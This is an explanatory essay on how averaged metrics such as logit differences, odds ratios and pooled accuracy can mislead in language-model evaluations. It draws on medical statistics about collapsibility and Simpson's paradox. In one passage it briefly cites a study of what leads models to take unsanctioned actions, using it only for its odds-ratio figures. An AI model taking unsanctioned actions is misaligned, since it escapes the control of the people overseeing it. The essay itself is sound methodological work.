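# When averaged effect sizes mislead in model evaluations and interpretability

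## Effects, scales and averages

Researchers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and report an average rather than the result on each prompt. The average might be the share of right answers, the mean change after a new instruction, or the share of comparisons that one model wins. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, also report averages when they alter part of a network and measure how much the output changes. These averages are convenient and often harmless, but an average can differ in size from the effect in every group of prompts, have the opposite sign from those effects, or describe no single prompt. Statisticians met these problems long before language models existed, mostly in medicine, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

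*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives a simple example from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model was given 300 sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", and it got 79.7% of them right. In 45 of the sentences the object being given was "the keys", and the model got only 6.7% of those right, compared with 92.5% of the other 255. The 79.7% average is correct, but it doesn't match the model's accuracy on any of the eight objects in the test, since accuracy was above 83% for each of the seven objects other than the keys. Across five random seeds for generating the sentences, accuracy on the keys stayed between 6.7% and 25.0%.

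### Measuring an effect

An example here is one prompt, or one matched pair of prompts, on which a researcher measures an effect. The per-example effect is the change in output on that example when the researcher changes the model, the wording of the prompt, or an internal activation (a number the network computes while producing its answer). A subgroup is a set of examples that share a feature, such as a topic, a language or a template.

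Most outcome measures start as a probability p, such as the probability that a model answers correctly or misbehaves. The risk difference is the probability under one condition minus the probability under another, and the risk ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The odds, p/(1−p), are the probability that the outcome occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of four to one. An odds ratio divides the odds under one condition by the odds under another. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and equals zero at a probability of one half.

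Which effects look alike depends on the scale. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study of what leads models to take unsanctioned actions, list four changes in a rate that all come to about a doubling of the odds:

| Change in rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
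| 33% to 50% | 17 points | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 1.02 | 2.0 |

Järviniemi and colleagues consider this an advantage of the odds ratio. They object to using differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points. Someone who has to deal with the incidents would weigh the rows differently, because the change in the third row adds seventeen incidents per hundred runs and the change in the first row adds one.

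Log-odds also have a technical advantage, because they remain sensitive to changes near 0 and 1, where probabilities barely move. Log-probabilities fix this near 0 but not near 1, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out. The problem is common in practice. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements in language models, 59% of the benchmark examples had a probability of "acceptable" below 0.1, so the study measured shifts on a logarithmic scale.

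### Logits and logit differences

The word "logit" has two meanings. Statisticians use it for the log-odds. In a language model, a logit is the raw score z that the network gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. From here on "logit" means the raw score, and the statisticians' quantity is always "log-odds". A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

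Divide the probability of token a by that of token b, and the denominator cancels because both share it:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

A logit difference is therefore the log of the ratio of two token probabilities. A difference of 4 means that one token is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the other, regardless of the probabilities of other tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, uses logit differences because they measure how strongly a model favours the right count over its rivals, while accuracy shows only which count ranked first.

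The two meanings of "logit" are connected. *RATIO* (2026), a paper on compressed reasoning models, derives the log-odds of one token against all others:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \log\sum_{j \neq a} e^{z_j}$$

If there is a single alternative, the sum has one term and the log-odds equal the logit difference. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the two can differ greatly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the name-completion task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences. The mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of 35 to 1 between the names, so most of the remaining 51% must have gone to tokens that are neither name. This probably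 explains some of the gap between 99.3% and the 79.7% reported by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who scored the first word the model produced. Under their rule, any third word counts as a failure, even if the right name outscores the wrong one.

Suppose now that a researcher averages logit differences over n examples. Write rᵢ for the ratio of the two token probabilities on example i. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log r_i = \log\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n}$$

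Each ratio on the right is the odds of one answer against the other, so the mean logit difference is the log of the geometric mean of these odds. A single example with enormous odds can outweigh several with mediocre odds.

### Two prompts, two verdicts

When a model must choose between one right answer and one wrong answer, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1+e⁻ᵈ), the logistic function of the logit difference d. A change such as a new system prompt might move d from 4 to 8 on one prompt and from 1 to −1 on another.

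| Scale | Before: prompt A | Before: prompt B | Before: average | After: prompt A | After: prompt B | After: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Odds of right answer (geometric mean) | 54.6 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 2,981 | 0.37 | 33.1 |
| Probability of right answer | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.9997 | 0.269 | 0.634 |
| Right answers | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

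The model's mean logit difference improved from 2.5 to 3.5, but its mean probability worsened from 0.857 to 0.634, and it now answers one prompt correctly instead of two.

The reason is the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at its ends. Its slope at any point is p(1−p). That comes to 0.25 at a logit difference of 0, to 0.018 at 4, and to 0.0003 at 8. Prompt A began at a probability of 0.982 and had only 0.018 left to gain. Four extra logits won nearly all of it, and four hundred could not have won more. Prompt B slid two logits down the steep part of the curve and lost 0.462. So the effects are +4 and −2 on one scale, and +0.018 and −0.462 on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a practical version of the same point: adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending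 on where it started. (They still favour logit differences for tracing effects inside a network.)

The averages could not have disagreed in direction if the logit difference had moved the same way in both prompts. The logistic function always increases, so if every logit difference goes up, every two-way probability goes up too. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, prove a corresponding result for medical treatments. Averaging on the log-odds scale and averaging on the probability scale can rank two treatments differently only if the better treatment is not the same for everyone. In one of their examples, a quarter of patients carry a biomarker. Treatment B leads to the fewest harmful events overall and treatment C has the best average log odds ratio, but B is not the best choice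 for either group of patients. The guarantee is weaker for language models because it assumes only two possible answers. Over a full vocabulary, the logit difference between the right and wrong names can rise in every prompt while the right name's probability falls, because a third token's logit rises more than either name's.

Two measures of an effect can disagree for reasons other than scale. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models pick one of several candidates and name one they had ruled out. He then added the same irrelevant sentence to the profile of either the rejected candidate or one the model had not mentioned. In a run with three models and six options, 36 items switched to the edited candidate only when the sentence was in the rejected profile, and 9 only when it was in the other, an odds ratio of 4.00. Yet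 the mean probability of choosing the edited candidate was 0.026 lower when the sentence was in the rejected profile. But the choices came from free text, while the probabilities came from a forced one-letter answer that was unavailable for many items. Rastogi also checked whether a few large changes in probability had outweighed many small ones. They had not, as the probability fell for 226 items and rose for 181.

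### Pooled effects, subgroup effects and the estimand

A conditional effect is an effect within a subgroup, or with other features held fixed. A marginal effect compares outcome rates after they have been pooled over the whole set of examples. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) defines the marginal effect as a comparison between the outcome if every patient had received the treatment and the outcome if every patient had received the control. It defines the conditional effect as the same comparison among only patients who share some characteristic.

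The average of conditional effects can differ from the marginal effect. In the two-prompt example, the conditional odds ratios are 54.6 and 0.14, and their geometric mean is 2.7. The marginal odds ratio, computed from the mean probabilities, is 0.29.

Any average across subgroups also needs weights, the share each subgroup contributes. In the GPT-2 test, the keys made up 15% of the sentences because the random generator happened to produce 45 of them. If they had made up half, the model would have scored about 50% with the same failure rates, and without them it would have scored 92.5%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) distinguishes the mix of prompts a researcher samples from the mix the conclusion is about. Only the second mix should determine the weights.

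An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the five attributes of an estimand listed in a guideline for clinical trials: the treatment, the target population, the outcome, the handling of events that interrupt treatment, and the summary measure. Evaluators of language models make most of the same choices. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) proposes a rule for one of them. If a result names a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" names the number of solved examples in the prompt, each value of that setting has its own estimand and should be reported separately. Interchangeable details, such as the order of answer options, are noise to average over.

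Confounding distorts a comparison when the conditions also differ in something else that affects the outcome. If one laboratory tested GPT-2 small with the keys sentences and another tested it without them, their scores for the same model would differ by 13 points. Giving both conditions the same prompts removes this source of confounding but doesn't resolve the choice of scale or weights, as the two-prompt example shows.

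### Four faults

A pooled effect can point the same way as every subgroup effect and still lie outside their range. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this the amalgamation paradox. Morris and colleagues construct a trial, with treatment perfectly balanced, in which the odds ratio is 9 in each of two equally large groups of patients but 5.4 when the groups are combined. Stata's *Probability differences and odds ratios measure conditional-on-covariate effects and population-parameter effects* has a similar case with simulated students. A higher test score multiplies each student's odds of graduating by 5.99, but the odds ratio calculated from the pooled rates is 3.12. The mean difference in probability is 0.258 whether it is calculated student by student or from the pooled rates, so the discrepancy comes from using the odds ratio.

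In the strict form of Simpson's paradox, the pooled effect has the opposite sign to the effect in every subgroup. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 90% and 30%. A is better on both, but if four fifths of A's questions are hard and four fifths of B's are easy, A scores 51% overall and B scores 78%. The two-prompt example also produces opposite signs, but between two averages, and only because the results on the two prompts moved in opposite directions.

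Cancellation occurs when effects of opposite sign offset each other, so that the mean is near zero or looks like a weak, general effect. On a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found Llama-3.2-3B ahead of Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt, and behind it by 16.6 points with two. On average, Qwen2-1.5B was ahead by 6.4 points. Changing the wording of a prompt can also reverse an effect. In *ICE* (2026), one method for explaining GPT-2's outputs had a lead over another of +10.7, −11.8, +1.0, +2.9 and +10.0 points under five wordings of one task, which average to 2.6. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training against one kind of bias had no side effect on other kinds in a pooled analysis, but splitting the results by context showed clear harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this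 Simpson's paradox, using the term broadly to include effects that disappear when the data are pooled. Plotting the separate means makes cancellation easy to see. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) does this for its 50 prompts, and a wide spread in the plot means that some prompts raise a model's preference for a feature and others lower it.

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes during training. If a hundred test items each jump from failure to success at a different point in training, their mean rises smoothly. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked small models as they learned to match verbs to subjects. Average accuracy changed little until training steps 256 to 512 and then rose, gradually in the smaller models. But the results differed by sentence type. At first the models scored "is"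 above "are" in almost every context, so they got singular sentences right and plural ones wrong. Between steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on simple plural sentences but fell sharply on singular sentences with a plural noun just before the verb, such as "the athlete near the bikes is", as the models began to match the verb to the nearest noun.

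## Why a pooled odds ratio differs from the odds ratios of its parts

Suppose a researcher splits a prompt set into two equal halves, one hard and one easier, and runs every prompt with and without a new instruction. The instruction raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 in the hard half and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the easier half. Both conditions use the same prompts, so there is no confounding.

| | Success rate without | Success rate with | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
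|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Easier half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Both halves pooled | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The odds rise ninefold in each half, from 1/9 to 1 in one and from 1 to 9 in the other. The pooled odds rise only 5.44-fold, from 0.43 to 2.33. Any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9, so the pooled odds ratio is not a weighted average of the odds ratios in the two halves. The trial that Morris and colleagues constructed has the same odds ratios.

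The other two measures behave better. The risk difference is 0.4 in every row. The pooled risk ratio of 2.33 is not the simple average of 5 and 1.8, which would be 3.4, but it is their average weighted by baseline risk, meaning the success rate without the instruction:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1.8}{0.1 + 0.5} = \frac{1.4}{0.6} = 2.33$$

The pooled odds ratio differs from the odds ratio in each half because odds are successes per failure, and the instruction changes the number of failures. If each half has 100 prompts, the hard half has 90 failures without the instruction and the easier half has 50. The pooled odds are all the successes divided by all the failures, 60/140, which is the average of the two halves' odds weighted by their failures. With the instruction, the failures drop to 50 and 10, so the weight on the hard half, which has the lower odds, rises from 64% to 83%. Had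 the weights stayed at 90 and 50, the pooled odds with the instruction would have been 3.86 instead of 2.33, and the pooled odds ratio would have been exactly 9, the same as in each half.

### What collapsibility means

A measure of effect is collapsible if, without confounding, its marginal value is always a weighted average of its subgroup values, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The name comes from "collapsing" a table of counts, which means adding up the counts over one of the variables, such as which half a prompt belongs to.

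The risk difference and the risk ratio both pass. Let subgroup k make up a share wₖ of the examples in both conditions, and let its success rate be aₖ without the intervention and bₖ with it. Then

$$\sum_k w_k b_k - \sum_k w_k a_k = \sum_k w_k\,(b_k - a_k)$$

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k a_k} = \sum_k \left(\frac{w_k a_k}{\sum_j w_j a_j}\right)\frac{b_k}{a_k}$$

The weights in the first line are the subgroup shares. In the second line, they are the shares multiplied by baseline risk. These weights are positive and sum to one, so the pooled risk ratio always lies within the range of the subgroup risk ratios. The two halves above prove that no such formula exists for the odds ratio.

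Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, use a stricter definition for a single table of data. A measure is strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every subgroup and in the pooled data. In their example, treatment raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 in one subgroup and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the other. The risk difference is strictly collapsible because it is 0.2 in both subgroups and in the pooled data. The risk ratio is not, because it is 1.33 in one subgroup and 2.00 in the other, though a suitably weighted average of the two equals the pooled value of 1.50. The odds ratio is not strictly collapsible either, because it is 2.67 in both subgroups but 2.25 in the pooled data.

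For two conditions, two subgroups and a yes-or-no outcome, Wermuth (1987), in *Parametric Collapsibility and the Lack of Moderating Effects in Contingency Tables*, proved exactly when an odds ratio shared by both subgroups stays the same after pooling. If the subgroup mix is the same in both conditions, this happens only when the treatment has no effect or the subgroups have the same success rate as each other under each condition. So if both conditions use the same prompt set and its halves differ in difficulty, any real effect with a common odds ratio will have a pooled odds ratio closer to 1.

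The discrepancy isn't always visible. Wermuth also constructs a trial at two clinics in which the success rate rises from 20% to 30% at one and from 50% to 75% at the other. The risk ratio is 1.5 at each clinic and overall. The odds ratios are 1.7 and 3.0, and the pooled odds ratio is 2.25. The pooled value looks like an ordinary average because it falls between the two, but the same shrinkage has affected it.

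Non-collapsibility is also easy to mistake for confounding. Greenland and colleagues separate the two by changing one number in their example. At first, the treated and comparison groups each contain 1,000 people from each subgroup. The pooled odds ratio of 2.25 is the true effect of treatment on the odds in the treated group, even though the odds ratio within each subgroup is 2.67. They then enlarge the less successful subgroup of the comparison group to 1,500. The comparison group's success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the pooled odds ratio rises to 2.67, matching the subgroups. But the true effect on the treated group's odds is still 2.25, so the pooled odds ratio is now confounded. A researcher who tested for confounding by comparing the pooled and subgroup odds ratios would report it in the first case, where there is none, and miss it in the second.

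### The curve that causes it

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain the shrinkage with a graph that has the untreated probability of success on one axis and the treated probability on the other. If treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 9, an untreated probability p becomes

$$g(p) = \frac{9p}{1 + 8p}$$

This curve rises steeply near 0 and flattens near 1. It takes 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9, as in the two halves, and it takes the mean of the two starting values, 0.3, to 0.79. The mean of the two end values is only 0.7, because averaging the outputs of a curve that bends downwards always gives less than applying the curve to the average input (Jensen's inequality). The pooled data therefore move from 0.3 to 0.7, whereas a single prompt with the same odds ratio would have moved from 0.3 to 0.79. If the odds ratio is below 1, the curve bends upwards, and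 the pooled odds ratio is again too close to 1.

A constant risk difference or a constant risk ratio gives a straight line, so averaging before applying the effect gives the same result as averaging after. But a straight line can leave the range of possible probabilities. For example, a risk ratio of 5 would turn a probability of 0.5 into 2.5. As Daniel and colleagues point out, a curve that stays between 0 and 1 at both ends has to bend, and non-collapsibility follows from the bend.

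The pooled odds ratio can be much smaller than the individual ones. In one of their examples, the log-odds of success without treatment are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, but the pooled odds ratio is only about 1.6. Most of these people were almost certain to succeed or fail without treatment, so a tenfold change in their odds hardly alters their probability of success.

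### How much a small effect shrinks

For a small effect there is an exact formula. Let x be the strength of an intervention, and suppose that each unit of x adds β to the log-odds of success on every example. Here β is the conditional slope. Let pᵢ be the probability of success on example i, and let m be the mean of these probabilities over all n examples. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1−p), so

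$$\frac{dp_i}{dx} = \beta\,p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{dm}{dx} = \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

To find the pooled slope, convert the change in m back to log-odds by dividing it by m(1−m):

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \beta\;\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{m(1-m)}$$

The mean of p(1−p) is the mean of p minus the mean of p². Since the mean of p² equals m² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the success probabilities across examples, the numerator is m(1−m) − Var(p). This gives

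$$\text{pooled slope} = \beta\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}\right)$$

m(1−m) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result on a randomly chosen example, and Var(p) is the part of that variance that comes from differences between examples. So the factor in brackets is the share of the variance that remains once the example is known. If every example has the same success probability, the factor is 1 and pooling doesn't distort the odds ratio. As the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, the factor approaches 0.

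In the two halves, the factor is 0.81 before the instruction, falls to 0.75 halfway along the log-odds scale, where the success rates are 0.25 and 0.75, and returns to 0.81 at the end. Its average over the whole path is 0.77, which is log 5.44 divided by log 9. In the example by Daniel and colleagues, the factor is about 0.2 at the start. Multiplying log 10 by 0.2 and exponentiating gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.6.

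GPT-2 small's accuracy is 6.7% on the keys sentences and 92.5% on the others. If we treat these as the probabilities of a right answer in each group, the difference between the groups accounts for 58% of the variance in right and wrong answers. A small intervention that added the same amount to the log-odds in both groups would therefore change the pooled log-odds by about 42% of that amount.

Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, derive the same factor differently. For an omitted variable with two values, such as hard and easy, they write the factor as 1 minus the product of two differences. The first is the difference in success rate between hard and easy examples. The second is the difference in the share of hard examples between successes and failures. If the variable is unrelated to the treatment, the product simplifies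 to Var(p)/(m(1−m)).

Because the factor lies between 0 and 1, the pooled slope is closer to zero than β but has the same sign. Pooling also preserves the sign of large effects and of effects that differ in size between subgroups. If every subgroup's success rate goes up, and each subgroup has the same weight in both conditions, then the mean success rate goes up, and so do the pooled odds. When the mix of subgroups changes with the treatment, Stanghellini and Doretti's formula gains a second term, which can outweigh the first and reverse the sign, as in Simpson's paradox.

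### When difficulty follows a bell curve

The exact factor depends on the success probability of every example. A simpler approximation is available if the log-odds of success follow a normal distribution across examples, with standard deviation σ. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, a paper about repeated measurements on the same people, gave

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,\sigma^2}}$$

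The 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve, which it closely resembles. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed difficulty gives another cumulative normal curve, stretched horizontally by a factor equal to the square root.

If σ = 2, about two thirds of the prompts have success probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. The square root is then 1.54, so the pooled slope is 65% of the conditional slope. An intervention that doubled the odds on every prompt would have a pooled odds ratio of about 1.57.

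*Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010), which alerted many sociologists to the problem, measured the shrinkage by simulation. Mood generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each, in which two unrelated predictors affected the outcome. One had a true slope of 1, and she estimated that slope with the other predictor left out. The omitted predictor's contribution to the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2.

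| Spread of log-odds from the omitted predictor (σ) | Exact factor where mean success is 50% | Approximation of Zeger and colleagues | Mean slope in Mood's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The approximation slightly understates the shrinkage, by about four percentage points in the last row. A spread of 0.5 would matter little in most evaluations, but a spread of 2 shrinks the slope by more than a third.

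### Coefficients that rise when nothing was confounded

In logistic regression, each predictor adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to the log-odds of the outcome. When the instruction is the only predictor in a model fit to both halves together, its coefficient is log 5.44, or 1.69. Adding a second predictor for which half a prompt belongs to raises that coefficient to log 9, or 2.20, even though the second predictor is uncorrelated with the instruction. In ordinary linear regression, adding such a predictor would not change the coefficient, so a researcher used to linear models might mistakenly conclude that the first estimate was confounded.

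Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi (1984) worked out when this happens in randomised experiments. Omitting a predictor that is balanced between the treatment groups is generally harmless only if the model is linear in the outcome or in the logarithm of its expected value. For a yes-or-no outcome, the coefficients of those models are risk differences and log risk ratios. The paper's title used the phrase "biased estimates", and the word "biased" stuck. Fifteen years later, Greenland and colleagues objected that the smaller coefficient correctly estimates the effect on the pooled odds, and is wrong only when read as the effect within a subgroup or on an individual.

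Daniel and colleagues point out that each set of predictors defines its own conditional odds ratio, so two analysts who include different predictors are estimating different quantities. This also explains an apparent paradox in clinical trials. Including a strong predictor of the outcome increases the treatment coefficient's standard error, yet makes it easier to detect that the treatment works, because the coefficient itself grows proportionally more.

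You can include predictors in the model and still report the marginal odds ratio. Daniel and colleagues describe a simple way to compute it: fit the full model, use it to predict each example's probability of success under both conditions, average the predictions for each condition, and form the odds ratio from the two averages. For the two halves, the model's coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 9, and this method gives a marginal odds ratio of 5.44.

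Mood illustrates the rising coefficient with simulated data on who goes to university. IQ and sex both affect the outcome but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient for IQ is 0.80 when IQ is the only predictor and 0.99 when sex is added, so the odds ratio rises from 2.24 to 2.69. In another simulated dataset, the coefficient rises from 0.63 to 1.01 while the average effect on the probability barely changes, from 0.143 to 0.142.

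Adding an unrelated predictor can only push a log-odds coefficient away from zero. Mood therefore concludes that if a coefficient shrinks when a predictor is added, the cause must be a correlation between the two predictors. If the coefficient grows, the cause is ambiguous, and if it stays the same, two changes may have cancelled out.

Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, show how to separate confounding from non-collapsibility. In their simulated dataset, the pooled odds ratio is 2.30 and the odds ratio within each of two subgroups is 2.67. The treated group contained more people from the subgroup with the higher success rate, which inflated the pooled figure. Averaging the subgroup success rates with the same weights for the treated and untreated groups removes this confounding and gives an odds ratio of 1.76. Confounding therefore raised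 the odds ratio from 1.76 to 2.30, and the gap between 1.76 and 2.67 is due to non-collapsibility. Comparing only 2.30 with 2.67 would wrongly suggest that the subgroups had been masking part of the effect. When measuring confounding, Karlson and colleagues recommend comparing marginal odds ratios only with other marginal ones, and conditional odds ratios only with other conditional ones.

### Comparing effects across datasets

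Mood warns more broadly about comparing log-odds coefficients between groups, samples or years. Even when two studies use the same predictors, their coefficients depend on how much of the variation in the outcome those predictors leave unexplained. A smaller coefficient in one study might mean a weaker effect or just more unexplained variation.

The same problem arises when researchers compare an intervention's effect across two prompt sets. Suppose an instruction doubles the odds of success on every prompt. Without the instruction, every prompt in the first set has a success probability of 0.5. In the second set, 45% of the prompts have a probability of 0.02, 45% have 0.98, and 10% have 0.5. Both sets therefore start with a mean success rate of 50%.

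| | Mean success before | Mean success after | Odds ratio on each prompt | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 50% | 66.7% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second set | 50% | 53.0% | 2.0 | 1.13 |

The instruction doubles the odds of a right answer on every prompt in both sets, so on the log-odds scale it works equally well on all of them. The pooled odds ratio is lower in the second set because few of its prompts had an outcome in doubt. The risk difference doesn't recover the doubling either, since the gain is 16.7 points in one set and 3.0 in the other. But that gap is a real difference in the number of extra right answers, and readers can interpret it without knowing how the prompts vary in difficulty.

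Mood (2017), in a later paper also titled *Logistic regression*, gives a formula that separates the ingredients of a coefficient. It holds approximately when the logistic model fits well:

$$\beta \approx \frac{\text{average effect on the probability}}{m(1-m)\,(1-R^2)}$$

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model's predictors explain. Two coefficients can therefore differ because the effects on the probability differ, because the mean success rates differ, or because one model predicts the outcome better. In the second prompt set, a model that includes each prompt's difficulty as a predictor has an R² of about 0.83 before the instruction is added, so its coefficient is nearly six times as large as that of a model without difficulty, even though the average effect on the probability is the same. Reporting m and R² beside a coefficient would let readers see which of the three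 causes is responsible. The same caution applies to ratings fitted to pooled votes from language-model judges.

In *Logistic regression*, a conference talk replying to Mood, Buis (2015) says he thinks the warning about groups goes too far. He treats a probability as an assessment based on the information in a particular model. Adding information can move the predictions closer to 0 and 1, which allows each predictor to make a larger difference, so he thinks its effect should grow. By the same reasoning, if one group's outcomes are more predictable than another's, a larger odds ratio describes that group accurately. Buis agrees with Mood that coefficients from models with different predictors shouldn't be compared as if they were on the same scale.

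His defence holds for the two prompt sets if the claim is about pooled odds, which doubled in one set and rose by only 13% in the other. It doesn't support a claim about individual prompts. That claim would need repeated runs of each prompt in both conditions, or a statistical model that accounts for differences in prompt difficulty.

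## The dispute in medicine over which effect measure to report

Medical statisticians agree on this arithmetic but not on what to do about it. The dispute arises because doctors often treat patients who are sicker or healthier than the people in a drug trial. To predict what the drug will do for such a patient, a doctor estimates the patient's baseline risk and applies the published effect to it. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) points out that two standard guides to medical evidence, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, recommend using the risk ratio for this.

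The choice of measure changes the predicted benefit for a patient whose baseline risk differs from that in the trial. Suppose a drug cut the risk of an infection from 20% to 10% in a trial, and a patient's baseline risk is 60%. The patient's predicted risk with the drug is 50% if we assume the risk difference stays the same, 40% if we assume the odds ratio does, and 30% if we assume the risk ratio does. A measure is "portable" if it keeps the same value when the baseline risk changes, and much of the dispute is about which measure is portable. Evaluators face the same problem when they use an effect from one prompt set to predict the effect on another.

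### The case for the odds ratio

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, urged researchers to stop using the risk ratio in trials and in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. These percentages alone give an odds ratio of 2.42. The risk ratio also depends on how common lung cancer is, falling from 2.24 if 10% of the population has the disease to 1.11 if 90% does. Doi and colleagues conclude that the odds ratio measures only the strength of an effect, without mixing in the prevalence of the outcome as the risk ratio does.

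Defenders of the odds ratio also point out that a risk ratio of 3 can't apply to anyone whose baseline risk is above one third, because a probability can't exceed 1, but an odds ratio of 3 could apply to everyone. The odds ratio is also symmetric. If a model's accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, the ratio of success rates is 1.02 and the ratio of failure rates is 0.5, so the effect looks tiny or large depending on which outcome the researcher counts. The odds ratio is about 2 for successes and about 1/2 for failures, and because these are reciprocals, the effect is the same size either way.

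Critics replied that the odds ratio isn't collapsible. Doi and colleagues, including the biostatistician Frank Harrell, answered in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) that non-collapsibility "is not a bias" and that researchers should expect it whenever something besides the treatment affects the outcome. The curve in the previous section supports them, because a measure that can take one value for everyone while keeping probabilities between 0 and 1 must follow a curve. Someone who takes this view will distrust the pooled odds ratio rather than the odds ratio within each group. In the prompt set with two halves, the pooled value of 5.44 describes neither half, and it would become 7.21 if nine tenths of the prompts were hard, even though the odds ratio within each kind of prompt would still be 9.

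Doi and colleagues would convert the odds ratio to risks only at the end, to help with interpretation. If r₀ is the baseline risk, the risk with treatment is

$$r_1 = \frac{\mathrm{OR}\times r_0}{1 + (\mathrm{OR}-1)\,r_0}$$

One of their examples is a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, with a pooled odds ratio of 0.64 for death from the cancer and a pooled risk ratio of 0.75. At a baseline risk of 10%, the odds ratio implies that doctors must treat 30 patients to prevent one death, and the risk ratio implies 40. (The 2020 paper gives 58 and 80, which are the right figures for a baseline of 5%.)

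### The case for risk differences and risk ratios

Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the argument from Bayes' theorem circular. Their co-authors include Sander Greenland, who co-wrote the 1999 paper on collapsibility. In the smoking example, holding 77% and 58% fixed while the prevalence changes also fixes the odds ratio, because those two numbers determine it. Bayes' theorem doesn't require them to stay fixed. If smoking doubled everyone's risk instead, the risk ratio would stay constant, and the share of smokers among people without cancer would fall as cancer became more common.

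Both sides also appeal to data. Doi and colleagues analysed 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and the prevalence of the outcome. But they pooled trials of unrelated treatments, so this doesn't show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio in high-risk and low-risk patients. Xiao and colleagues examined how odds ratios and risk ratios correlated with baseline risk within 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. This is a better test because each meta-analysis groups trials that address a similar question. Each measure varied with baseline risk in some meta-analyses, and in some of these only the odds ratio did. They recommend reporting how an effect varies with baseline risk, whichever measure a researcher uses.

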